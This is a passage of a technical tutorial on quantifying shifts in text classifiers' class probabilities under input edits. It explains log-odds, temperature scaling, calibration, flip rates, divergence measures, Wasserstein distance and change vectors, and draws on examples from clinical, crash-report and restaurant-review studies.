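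Yang and colleagues used log-odds to measure a gender effect that they would mostly have missed by counting changed labels. They prompted Qwen3-32B to decide whether online biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would take the probability from 50% to 38% for a biography exactly on the boundary. But the logits had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few biographies were near the boundary and the swap rarely changed the answer.

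Testers should report probabilities when someone will act on them, for instance when a person reviews every text whose top label scores below 0.90. Log-odds are better for measuring whether the classifier depends on a fact, and whether it depends on that fact equally in texts where its confidence differs. However, a large change in log-odds may have no practical importance. For example, a rise in probability from one in a million to twenty in a million changes the log-odds by about 3. With more than two labels, the tester also has to state whether the odds compare a label with one named rival or with all the other labels together.

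The logits are worth saving because readers can later compute both measures from them, including log-odds that they couldn't recover from a probability rounded to 100.00%.

### Temperature scaling

Classifiers are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same positive number T before softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled texts. Guo and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and it remains a standard correction. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this fitted temperature from the more familiar setting that users adjust by hand to make generated text more varied, although the formula is the same.

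The order of the labels stays as it was, so accuracy does not change and neither does the flip rate. The measured shift in probability does change, as the two cases from above show:

| Logit difference | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 → 9 | 0.999994 → 0.99988 | 0.9975 → 0.9890 |
| 1 → −2 | 0.73 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.27 |

At T = 2, with the same classifier and the same edits, the first shift is about 70 times as large as before, while the second shrinks from 61 percentage points to 35.

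Temperature can also change which of two edits appears stronger. At T = 1, a fall in the logit difference from 9 to 4 moves the probability by 1.8 percentage points, and a fall from 0.1 to 0 moves it by 2.5. At T = 2, the same falls move it by 10.8 and 1.2 points. Changes in log-odds are all divided by T, so the ratio between two effects stays the same. This is another reason to prefer log-odds for comparing edits within one classifier. Comparing the log-odds of two different classifiers is harder, because each may need its own temperature.

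Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes for two-class problems, replaces the logit z with a·z + b. The constant b cancels when the tester subtracts one log-odds value from another, so it doesn't affect the shift in log-odds. But b can move the boundary between the labels, which can change the flip rate.

A temperature of 2 is low for some prompted models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. At T = 9, the fall from 12 to 9 would move the probability by six percentage points, about 500 times the shift at T = 1. A published shift in probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the temperature, which must be the same for both texts in a pair.

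### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the texts to which it gives a label a probability of 0.30, the label should be correct for 30%. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a classifier f, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that the classifier can produce. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency, giving larger bins more weight.

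The same work notes that a classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. If 30% of texts belong to a class, a program that outputs 0.30 for every text is perfectly calibrated. In a perturbation test, no edit would change that program's output, so good calibration does not establish that a classifier responds correctly to any particular fact.

Calibration is also an average over the kinds of text in the data, and an edit changes the mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash classifier gives some label a probability of 0.30 in a large group of reports, 4% of which involve a distracted driver. The label is correct for 31% of the reports without distraction and 6% of those with it. The classifier is calibrated on the group as a whole, because 0.96 × 0.31 + 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.30. If the tester now edits every report to include a distracted driver and the classifier still gives 0.30,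 that probability may be five times too high, even though the classifier was calibrated on the original group.

Calibration usually holds up reasonably well on new texts from the same source. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on a validation set carried over to the test set. Corrections can be less reliable when the source changes even slightly. Lin applied corrections fitted on one set of interviews to a related set with an automated interviewer and machine-made transcripts. The true share of people with depression was 34%, but the median share flagged before correction was 51%. Subtracting each model's average over-rating, measured on the first set, lowered the median to 23%, while resetting the threshold lowered it to 37%. Both corrections were fitted on the same data, so a tester cannot assume that a correction will transfer without checking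 it.

Much of the recent evidence on calibration comes from prompted models and shows large errors that are often easy to reduce. In *Safety-Flag*, every general-purpose model was overconfident, and fitting a single temperature cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The error can also depend on how a tester reads out the probabilities. When Cappelletti and colleagues wrote the start of Llama-3.1-8B's reply, without changing the model, a related error measure fell from 0.444 to 0.252 on one set of science questions.

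Fine-tuned classifiers need their own calibration measurements. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* cites evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning may make them less so. Training on labelled crash reports or symptom descriptions is a different process, so this evidence may not apply. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each of its fine-tuned models on texts reserved for that purpose. Ahmed did not evaluate calibration, but remarks that the 99.59% probability of impetigo, predicted after the silvery scales were removed from the description, is very high for such unspecific text. A clinician would probably still have considered several diagnoses.

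Edited texts have no recorded labels, so a tester cannot calculate their calibration error directly. The closest check is on real texts that already contain the target factor. Distracted drivers are rare in the Michigan data, but the test set is large enough to include thousands of them, and a tester could compare predicted and recorded errors for those crashes alone. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the probabilities on the edited reports, but a small gap would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because crashes that really involved distraction may differ from the edited ones in other ways, such as the road, the traffic or the time of day.

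## Measuring the size and direction of a shift

Once a tester has a class distribution for each text in a pair, the next step is to express the difference between the two as a number. Researchers use several measures for this, and they can disagree about which of two edits had the larger effect. An invented example with four labels, A to D, shows how they work:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
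| Before the edit (p) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After the edit (q) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Change (q − p) | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

### Flips and changes in one label

The flip rate counts changes in the top label. For N pairs, with distributions p_i before the edit and q_i after it,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax p_i ≠ argmax q_i]

Here argmax returns the most probable label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rate ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the top label changes from A to C, so the pair counts as a flip.

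Label flips are easy to explain, and a tester can count them even when a commercial model returns only a label. They are also the natural measure for edits meant to change the label, which is how Kalyvas and colleagues used them. For most other purposes, counting flips discards too much information. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as a change of prediction, while a rise from 1% to 49% does not, although the second shift is 24 times as large.

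In one such case from their experiments, a prompted model, Llama 2 70B, had to judge how two sentences were related. The first described children napping on a floor, and the second said that children were playing childish games. When the researchers inserted "gloriously" before "playing", about a fifth of the total probability moved between the labels, but "contradiction" remained the top label.

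How much this matters depends on the data. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into classification questions for 75 prompted models to test whether a model's explanation was more likely to mention an inserted word when the word had affected the prediction. They scored the effect both by the full shift in probability and by flips alone, and the flip-based scores accounted for 92% of the variance in the probability-based scores. However, each score summarised a whole dataset, and most insertions hardly affected the prediction. When nearly every shift is either tiny or very large, flips and probabilities give much the same information. They are less likely to do so for a classifier whose probabilities often shift by moderate amounts.

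The simplest alternative is to follow the probability of one label k:

Δ_k = q_k − p_k

This measure runs from −1 to +1, and its sign shows whether the label became more or less probable. It suits tests with an obvious label of interest, such as death in hospital. With two labels, it loses no information about the shift, because one label gains exactly what the other loses. With more than two, the result depends on the choice of label. In the example, a tester who tracked A would report a fall of 30 percentage points, and one who tracked D would report no change. The tester should therefore choose the label before seeing the results.

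### Total variation distance

Total variation distance combines the changes in all the labels:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

In the example, this is ½ × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.30. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every shift twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The result is the total probability that moved. Here B and C together gained 0.30, all of it from A.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give two other interpretations of this distance. First, it is the largest change in the probability of any group of labels. Here the probability of "B or C" rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and no other group of the four labels changes by more than 0.30. If someone later merges labels, the distance therefore limits how far the probability of any merged label can have moved. Second, it is the lowest rate at which a label drawn from p and a label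 drawn from q can differ, however one coordinates the two draws. In this example, the labels must differ at least 30% of the time.

Siegel and colleagues chose total variation for their 2024 test because it is symmetric and because changes among very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the classification, have little influence on it. The second property is a disadvantage when rare outcomes matter. If a label's probability falls from 0.1001 to 0.0001, the distance is 0.10, the same as for a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, although the first label has become about a thousand times less probable. Log-odds are better for detecting such a change. Total variation also has no sign and does not reflect any order among the labels.

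### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence and also known as relative entropy, depends on ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

With natural logarithms, the four terms in the example are 0.416 for A, −0.046 for B, −0.125 for C and 0 for D, which add up to 0.245 nats. This means that the log-probability of labels drawn at random from p is on average 0.245 lower under q than under p.

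Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to KL(q‖p) = 0.285, because the large relative rise in C now has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.10. Both versions are zero only when the distributions are identical, and neither has an upper limit. If the second distribution gives zero probability to a label that has a nonzero probability in the first, the divergence is infinite. Softmax never produces an exact zero in theory, but a computer may round a very small probability to zero. Adding a small constant to every probability avoids the infinity, but the result may then depend heavily on the constant.

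It is hard to judge from a KL divergence how much probability moved. A result called Pinsker's inequality gives a limit:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

The limit for a KL divergence of 0.245 nats is 0.35, and the true distance is 0.30. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small shift in probability, but a small shift can still produce a large divergence if a label was almost impossible.

Jensen-Shannon divergence solves the problems of asymmetry and infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

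JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

In the example, m is (0.45, 0.275, 0.225, 0.05). The two KL divergences are 0.068 and 0.059 nats, and their mean is 0.063. No label's probability in p or q can be more than twice its probability in m, so the ratios inside the logarithms never exceed 2. The mean therefore cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the mean is in bits, its maximum is 1, and its value in the example is 0.091.

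Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1, but it is not a share of the probability and does not grow in proportion to the shift. If a weaker edit moved the example distribution exactly half as far, to (0.45, 0.275, 0.225, 0.05), total variation would also halve, from 0.30 to 0.15. Jensen-Shannon divergence would fall by more than 70%, from 0.091 to 0.026 bits. In a classifier with two labels, a rise in one label's probability from 50% to about 58% gives a divergence of only 0.005 bits.

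### Why published figures may not be comparable

Papers differ in which distribution they put first in the KL divergence. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues calculate KL(q‖p), where q is the edited text's distribution and p is the original's, while Yang and colleagues calculate KL(p‖q). For the example pair, KL(q‖p) is 0.285 and KL(p‖q) is 0.245.

The reported value also depends on the base of the logarithm. The same 0.245 nats is 0.354 bits, so a reader who overlooks the unit may think one classifier is 44% more sensitive than another when they are equally sensitive. Papers don't always state the base. Yang and colleagues give the range of Jensen-Shannon divergence as 0 to 1, which suggests base 2, since natural logarithms would give a maximum of 0.693.

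Two other conventions cause similar confusion. Some authors leave out the ½ in total variation, as Gibbs and Su note, which would turn 0.30 into 0.60. The square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence is called Jensen-Shannon distance. In the example, the distance is 0.302 when the divergence is in bits, more than three times the divergence. Testers can avoid this confusion by publishing the formula or, better, the two distributions for every pair.

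A different problem arises when testers average KL over many pairs, because a few near-zero probabilities can dominate the result. Suppose that a classifier predicts death or survival and an edit raises the probability of death to 20% in two different texts. Before the edit the probability was 1% in one text and one in a billion in the other:

| Probability of death | TV | KL(q‖p), nats | KL(p‖q), nats | JS, nats |
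|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| 0.000000001 → 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.64 | 0.22 | 0.075 |

Nearly the same amount of probability moved in both texts, but KL(q‖p) is more than eight times as large in the second. If 99 other pairs each had a divergence of 0.01, this one pair would account for 79% of the total and raise the average from 0.01 to 0.046. KL(p‖q) is hardly affected here, but it can dominate an average in the same way when an edit pushes a probability close to zero. The fine-tuned classifiers in earlier sections often give probabilities this extreme, so an average KL should be reported with a median or an average total variation distance.

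### Labels with an order

The measures so far treat labels as unrelated categories, which is reasonable for diagnoses or types of driving error. But star ratings, injury severity and length of stay have an order, so a shift to a neighbouring label is smaller than a shift to the far end of the scale. Total variation does not capture this difference. If the labels are ordered A, B, C, D and 0.30 of the probability moves out of A, total variation is 0.30 whether it moves to B or to D.

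The simplest remedy is to give each label a value v_k and calculate the expected value:

E(p) = Σ p_k v_k

If the labels A to D stand for 1 to 4, the expected value in the example rises from 1.60 to 2.15, a shift of +0.55. The sign shows the direction along the scale. Lemberger and Saillenfest used this type of measure to report how many stars an edit added to a restaurant review's predicted rating. The measure can miss a change because movements in opposite directions cancel. If an edit changes (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) into (0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30), the total probability of the two middle labels falls from 0.80 to 0.40, but the expected value stays at 2.5.

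Wasserstein distance does not have this weakness. One way to picture it is to treat probability as sand piled on the labels and find the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For ordered labels it is easy to calculate from the cumulative probabilities P_k and Q_k, the chances of label k or anything below it:

W(p, q) = Σ |P_k − Q_k| × (v_{k+1} − v_k)

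The sum runs over every label except the last. In the example, the cumulative probabilities are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 before the edit and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 after it, so the distance is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.55. This distance equals the change in expected value because no probability needed to move down the scale. In the case where the expected value stayed at 2.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.40.

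The Wasserstein distance runs from 0 to the length of the scale, which is 3 here. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives a tighter upper limit for any particular pair of distributions, which is their total variation times the greatest distance between two points on the scale. The rule comes from probability theory but applies equally to a classifier's labels. On this scale, a total variation of 0.30 allows a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.90, which occurs when all of the probability that moves goes from one end to the other.

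Both measures require the tester to decide how far apart the labels are. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues divided length of stay in intensive care into four groups: 24 to 38 hours, 39 to 59, 60 to 112, and 113 to 657. They assigned each group its average stay in the training data and reported the expected stay in hours. Numbering the groups 1 to 4 would have treated the step into the longest group as equal to the others, although some patients in that group stay for weeks. With invented averages of 30, 50, 85 and 200 hours, the edit in the example would raise the expected stay from 49 hours to about 64.

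### Direction and monotonicity

Most of these measures, including Wasserstein distance, have no sign, so they give the size of a shift but not whether it went in the right direction. A directional test can use the sign of the change in a single label's probability or in the expected value. The share of edits that produce the expected sign is a simple score for the classifier.

The size and direction of a shift are separate properties, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. When Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their counterfactual representations with human-edited reviews, they wrote each shift as a list of changes in the probabilities of the five star ratings, like the bottom row of the first table. They treated each list as a vector and compared the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. For length, their method had an error of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the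 alternative of finding another review with the same opinions. The alternative was slightly better on angle, so which method ranks first depends on which error is reported.

Monotonicity is a stricter requirement than direction. It requires a larger edit to shift the prediction at least as much as a smaller one. If raising the heart rate from 80 to 100 beats per minute adds two percentage points to the predicted risk of death, raising it from 80 to 150 should add at least two.

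To apply this to different vital signs, Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues put them all on one scale of severity, using clinical guidelines. A heart rate of 51 to 90 is normal and scores 0. Rates of 41 to 50 and 91 to 110 score −1 and +1, and anything lower or higher scores −2 or +2. The change in severity for an edit is

Δs = |severity after the edit| − |severity before it|

Raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 takes the score from 0 to +2, so Δs is +2. The predicted risk of death and length of stay should both rise. A prediction moves in the correct direction if its change has the same sign as Δs.

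For monotonicity, the researchers averaged the change in the prediction at each value of Δs from −2 to +2. The averages must never fall as Δs increases, and they must be negative when severity falls and positive when it rises. This gives four comparisons and four signs to check. Every score in their results is a multiple of 12.5%, as it would be with eight checks, so a single failure lowers a model's score by 12.5 points.

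### Eight models on intensive-care notes

The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues randomly sampled 1,001 discharge summaries from the test set and removed everything that staff could not have known at admission. They also made a template version of each note, listing only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. They then changed one variable at a time, drawing up to five new values from each severity class or age group. This produced 166,731 edits, 141,706 to vital signs and the rest to age, gender or ethnicity.

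Eight prompted models with 14 billion parameters or more, as far as their sizes are public, predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of the four length-of-stay groups the patient would fall into. Two of them had extra training on medical texts, but none had any on these two tasks. The averages across the eight were as follows:

| Task and type of note | Accuracy | KL(q‖p) | Flip rate | Correct direction | Monotonicity |
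|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, full notes | 62% | 0.15 | 4.4% | 67.1% | 90.6% |
| Mortality, template notes | 84% | 1.34 | 21.9% | 87.9% | 92.2% |
| Length of stay, full notes | 29% | 0.03 | 3.4% | 65.2% | 95.3% |
| Length of stay, template notes | 26% | 1.11 | 29.0% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The same edits had a far larger effect on template notes. The researchers suggest that a model has to rely on the vital signs when the note contains little else, whereas a full note gives it other information to use. This is plausible, and some reduction in the effect is appropriate, because a doctor would also give a single heart rate less weight after reading the patient's history. Another possible explanation is that parts of the full note contradict the edit. For example, a note edited to show a high fever may still describe a patient with no sign of infection. In either case, testers cannot rely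 on results from templates to predict how a model will respond to real notes.

The caution described above applies to the average KL values. On full notes, LLaMA-3.3-70B had an average KL of 0.97 for mortality with a standard deviation of 2.31, which suggests that a minority of values were very large. The average for the other seven models was about 0.04. The contrast with the template notes does not depend on LLaMA-3.3-70B, because KL was higher on template notes than on full notes for all eight models, and the median across models rose from 0.01 to about 0.74.

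Flip rates mostly rose too, but not for GPT-OSS-120B. Its KL for mortality increased from 0.06 on full notes to 0.21 on templates, while its flip rate fell from 4.1% to 1.6%. On the same templates, the medical model Meditron3-Phi4-14B had almost the same KL, 0.22, but changed its top label in 26.6% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate was probably low because it almost always predicted survival on the templates, so its probabilities could move a good deal without reaching the decision boundary. Its accuracy of 93% and average recall of 0.50 over the two labels are what a classifier that always predicts survival would score.

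Meditron3-Phi4-14B is a version of Phi4-14B with further training on medical texts. On template notes for mortality, Phi4-14B had an average KL of 1.37, more than six times that of the medical version. The flip rates were much closer, at 32.4% for Phi4-14B and 26.6% for the medical version, and both models moved in the correct direction for about 90% of edits. KL alone may therefore exaggerate how much the medical training reduced sensitivity to vital signs. For length of stay, Phi4-14B again had a much higher KL (0.62 against 0.13), but the flip rates were similar (36.9% and 38.1%). A higher softmax temperature would have a similar effect, so the medical version may just have been less confident. The researchers did not fit a temperature for each model, so it is unclear whether this explains the difference in KL.

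### A large shift in no particular direction

GPT-OSS-120B's predictions of length of stay from template notes show most clearly why direction should be measured separately from size. The edits clearly affected its predictions, with an average KL of 0.51 and a change in the top label for 27.2% of edits. But the expected stay moved in the correct direction only 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. OpenBioLLM-70B had an average KL of only 0.02 on the same task, but its expected stay moved in the correct direction 81.5% of the time.

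GPT-OSS-120B did not necessarily misunderstand the vital signs, since its mortality predictions from the same notes moved in the correct direction for 82.4% of edits. The rule that worse vital signs mean a longer stay may be partly wrong, because patients in a critical state sometimes die early, which shortens their stay. A model that took this into account would move against the rule in some of the most severe cases. An average over all edits does not show whether this happened, so a tester would have to check whether the probability went to the shortest stays when the vital signs were worst.

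A model can score well on direction and still predict the outcome poorly. The models mostly moved their predictions the way the guidelines imply, but they were right only 26% of the time on average on template notes. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, because the four length-of-stay groups were about equally common. Conventional machine-learning programs trained on the same variables reached only 28% to 29%, so the variables are weak predictors of how long a patient will stay.

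Monotonicity scores can also look better than the individual predictions behind them, because the checks use averages. On full notes, GPT-OSS-120B passed all eight checks for length of stay, although only 57.6% of its individual shifts had the correct sign. Small errors in both directions cancel over tens of thousands of edits. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how the prediction will shift for any one patient, even though it is good evidence about the average response.

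Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues name the symmetrical scale as a limitation because it treats very low and very high values as equally severe, although their clinical effects may differ. For example, systolic blood pressures of 65 and 145 both score 2, but in intensive care the first is usually far more alarming. An edit from 65 to 145 has a Δs of zero and so no expected direction, even though most clinicians would call it an improvement. The average systolic pressure among these patients was about 129, which the scale already classes as high. Lowering it to 105 therefore counts as a recovery, and a model that predicted no benefit from this change would be penalized for a reasonable answer.

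The researchers also acknowledge that they drew values evenly from each class, which produces some very rare ones. The lowest class for heart rate runs from 1 to 40 beats per minute, so about half the values drawn from it are 20 or below. Few patients have a heart rate that low, and a model's strong response to one is weak evidence of how it handles the difference between 45 and 55.

No severity scale exists for age, gender or ethnicity, so the researchers could measure only the size and direction of those shifts, not whether they were correct. Age had the largest effect, with longer predicted stays for older patients. Gender and ethnicity had smaller effects on average, but some of these edits changed the top label in up to 23% of cases. Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted shorter stays for women and for White and Asian or Pacific patients, and longer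 stays for Black patients. The researchers note that this pattern matches known inequalities in health care. However, they did not compare these edits with neutral rewordings, so some of the label changes may reflect sensitivity to any change in the text.

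## Which labels gain and which lose

Total variation measures how much probability an edit moved but does not identify which labels gained or lost it. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to explanations based on a distance between distributions.

The simplest remedy is to list the change in every label's probability:

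Δ = (q₁ − p₁, q₂ − p₂, …, q_K − p_K)

This list is the signed change vector, and its pattern of gains and losses is the reallocation. For the four-label example in the last section, the vector is (−0.30, +0.05, +0.25, 0). The probabilities sum to one before and after the input changes, so the entries sum to zero, and one label can gain only if another loses. With K labels, only K − 1 changes can vary freely, so six can vary freely for the seven driving errors in the study by Chen and colleagues. A reader can calculate total variation from the vector, but different vectors can have the same total variation.

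### CEBaB and its successors

CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews from earlier sections, was an early benchmark to treat a concept's effect as a vector. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined the effect of changing one opinion in a review x as

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

where x′ is the edited review and N gives the classifier's scores for all the labels. Averaging these differences over many reviews gives the concept's overall effect.

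The benchmark was designed to grade explanation methods by comparing the effect each method predicts for a change with the measured difference. Crowd workers edited the original OpenTable restaurant reviews, expanding them into a collection of 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, most of the five people who checked the result agreed that the opinion had changed as intended. But the edits were often large, and some replaced most of the original wording.

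Five people also gave each whole review a star rating, so the classifier's response can be compared with that of human readers. The classifier here was a fine-tuned BERT model:

| Opinion changed from bad to good | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, and both rank the four concepts in the same order. But BERT responded about 45% more strongly than people did to a change in service. These averages also use only BERT's most probable rating, so they don't show which ratings gained. An average rise of one star could mean that every two-star review rose to three stars, or that a quarter of the one-star reviews rose to five and the rest didn't change.

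A concept with several values needs a separate vector for each replacement of one value with another, because the effects differ. For example, removing a bad opinion has a smaller effect than reversing it. Lemberger and Saillenfest also recommend analyzing factors such as race value by value, because this can show which group a classifier treats differently.

On CEBaB, most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline that found another review with the same opinions as the edited one and used that review's scores instead. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) reported much better results from prompting a language model to write the edited text.

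In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that CEBaB is too easy for current models because its reviews are short and involve only four concepts. They also object that human edits only approximate the true counterfactual. In their benchmark, a set of equations determines the facts about an invented person, and GPT-4o writes a text from those facts. To make a counterfactual, they change one fact, let the equations update every fact that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same outline and background details.

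In LIBERTy's job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. The change vector includes these knock-on effects, which an ordinary perturbation test deliberately excludes. The two procedures can therefore give different vectors for the same applicant, and both can be correct because they measure different effects.

The methods also ranked differently on LIBERTy. Texts edited by a prompted model predicted the reference vectors with an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best method, which used a fine-tuned model to find a similar existing text, had an error of 0.34. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps on CEBaB but not on LIBERTy, where the counterfactuals come from equations.

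Toker and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity by adding up the absolute values in the change vector, which gives twice the total variation. When they changed a nurse's gender in interviews about workplace violence, a fine-tuned Qwen model scored 1.314, close to the true effect of 1.271 in the equations. GPT-4o, which had no training on these data, scored 0.594. They conclude that prompted models are less sensitive to demographic facts, probably because developers trained them to be. But for race in the same interviews, GPT-4o scored 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.484. A score close to the true effect doesn't show that the right labels moved, because taking absolute values discards the signs.

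### What softmax predicts

To judge whether a reallocation is surprising, a tester needs to know what it would look like if the edit had affected only one label. Softmax gives a precise answer. The ratio between two labels' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if only label a's logit changes, the ratio stays the same for every pair of labels that doesn't include a. The other labels must therefore all grow or shrink by the same factor:

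q_j = p_j × (1 − q_a) / (1 − p_a)   for every label j other than a

A label that had twice the probability of another before the edit still has twice its probability afterwards, and so receives twice as much of what a lost. In the four-label example, A fell from 0.60 to 0.30, and the total for the other labels rose from 0.40 to 0.70. If only A's logit had changed, B, C and D would each have grown by a factor of 1.75:

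| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Proportional sharing | 0.30 | 0.4375 | 0.175 | 0.0875 |
| Observed after the edit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Observed minus proportional | 0 | −0.1375 | +0.175 | −0.0375 |

C has twice the probability that proportional sharing would give it, while B and D have less than their proportional shares. The edit therefore favoured C over B and D. Because B gained five percentage points, someone looking only at the change vector might think the edit slightly favoured B as well.

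This comparison assumes that A is the label whose logit changed. A tester can avoid the assumption by dividing each label's new probability by its old one. If only one logit had changed, the other three labels would have the same quotient. Here the quotients (0.5, 1.2, 3.5 and 1.0) all differ, so the edit must have changed at least three of the four logits.

Proportional sharing describes the simplest case, but a correct classifier need not follow it, because many facts bear on several labels at once. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use patient descriptions from LIBERTy in which the possible diseases are migraine, sinusitis and influenza. They prompt a model to identify which of the three diseases each symptom supports. A headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. If so, deleting the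 headache should lower the probabilities of migraine and sinusitis relative to that of influenza, and proportional sharing should fail.

Before running a test, a tester could write down which diseases they expect each symptom to support. With three diseases there are eight possible answers, from "none" to "all three". A symptom that supports all three equally does not help to choose between them. In the study by Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, the model itself generated answers of this kind, so they could not serve as an independent check on it.

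### Why transfers between labels are not observed

It is tempting to read a change vector as a record of transfers, as if C had taken its 0.25 from A. In the four-label example this does no harm, because A was the only label that lost probability. The reading breaks down when several labels lose and several gain. Suppose that an edit changes the distribution from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2). A and B each lose 0.10, and C and D each gain 0.10. At least three accounts fit these figures equally well:

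| | A to C | A to D | B to C | B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second account | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Third account | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Infinitely many sets of transfers between labels would turn the class probabilities for the original text into those for the edited text. More data about this pair of texts would not settle which set is right, because no transfer took place. The classifier computed the second set of probabilities from the edited text alone. A tester who draws a diagram with arrows between labels therefore needs a rule for drawing them, and should state that rule.

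Changes in the top label are easier to interpret because every text has one top label before the edit and one after. A tester can therefore count how many texts went from label A to label C.

Optimal transport is one rule for assigning transfers. The tester sets a penalty c_jk for moving a unit of probability from label j to label k. The method then finds the amounts T_jk that turn the first distribution into the second with the lowest total penalty, Σ T_jk c_jk. When the penalties are distances along a scale, this lowest total is the Wasserstein distance from the last section. The method produces a specific set of transfers, but it assumes that probability moves in the way that minimizes the total penalty, which the classifier's output cannot confirm.

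The result also depends on the costs, and several accounts can tie for the lowest total cost. If A to D are steps on a scale and the cost is the number of steps, all three accounts in the table have a total cost of 0.40. So does a fourth, in which 0.10 moves from A to B, 0.20 from B to C and 0.10 from C to D. If the cost is the square of the number of steps, the fourth account has the lowest total. It moves probability into B, although B lost probability overall.

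Diagnoses have no such scale, so the tester would have to decide how similar any two diseases are. If the tester gives moves between skin diseases a low cost, the method will use those moves whenever the totals allow it. A finding that probability mostly moved between skin diseases would then partly reflect the tester's assumption. Optimal transport is most useful when the costs have a meaning outside the test, such as the harm of confusing one diagnosis with another.

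### Evidence for and against a label

A label can lose probability even when the edit supports it, if the edit supports another label more. Suppose a classifier gives migraine, sinusitis and influenza a probability of one third each. The tester adds a symptom that leaves influenza's logit unchanged, raises migraine's by 1 and raises sinusitis's by 3. The probabilities become 0.11 for migraine, 0.84 for sinusitis and 0.04 for influenza. Migraine loses about two thirds of its probability because the symptom favors sinusitis over migraine. The symptom also favors migraine over influenza, so migraine is now 2.7 times as probable as influenza.

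Noé and colleagues use compositional data analysis to handle this. Geologists and chemists use the same mathematics for data such as the proportions of minerals in a rock, where only the ratios between the parts carry information. Applied to a pair of texts, the basic quantity is the change in the log-odds of two labels:

log(q_j / q_k) − log(p_j / p_k)

A third label cannot affect this quantity, but a classifier with 24 labels has 276 pairs of labels. A more compact summary, the centred log-ratio, compares each label with the average of them all:

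c_k = log(q_k / p_k) − average of log(q_j / p_j) over all labels j

In the four-label example, the centred values are −0.88 for A, 0.00 for B, +1.07 for C and −0.19 for D. Like the entries of the change vector, they sum to zero. B gained five percentage points, but its centred value is almost exactly zero. D's value is negative even though its probability did not change, because D fell relative to the average label.

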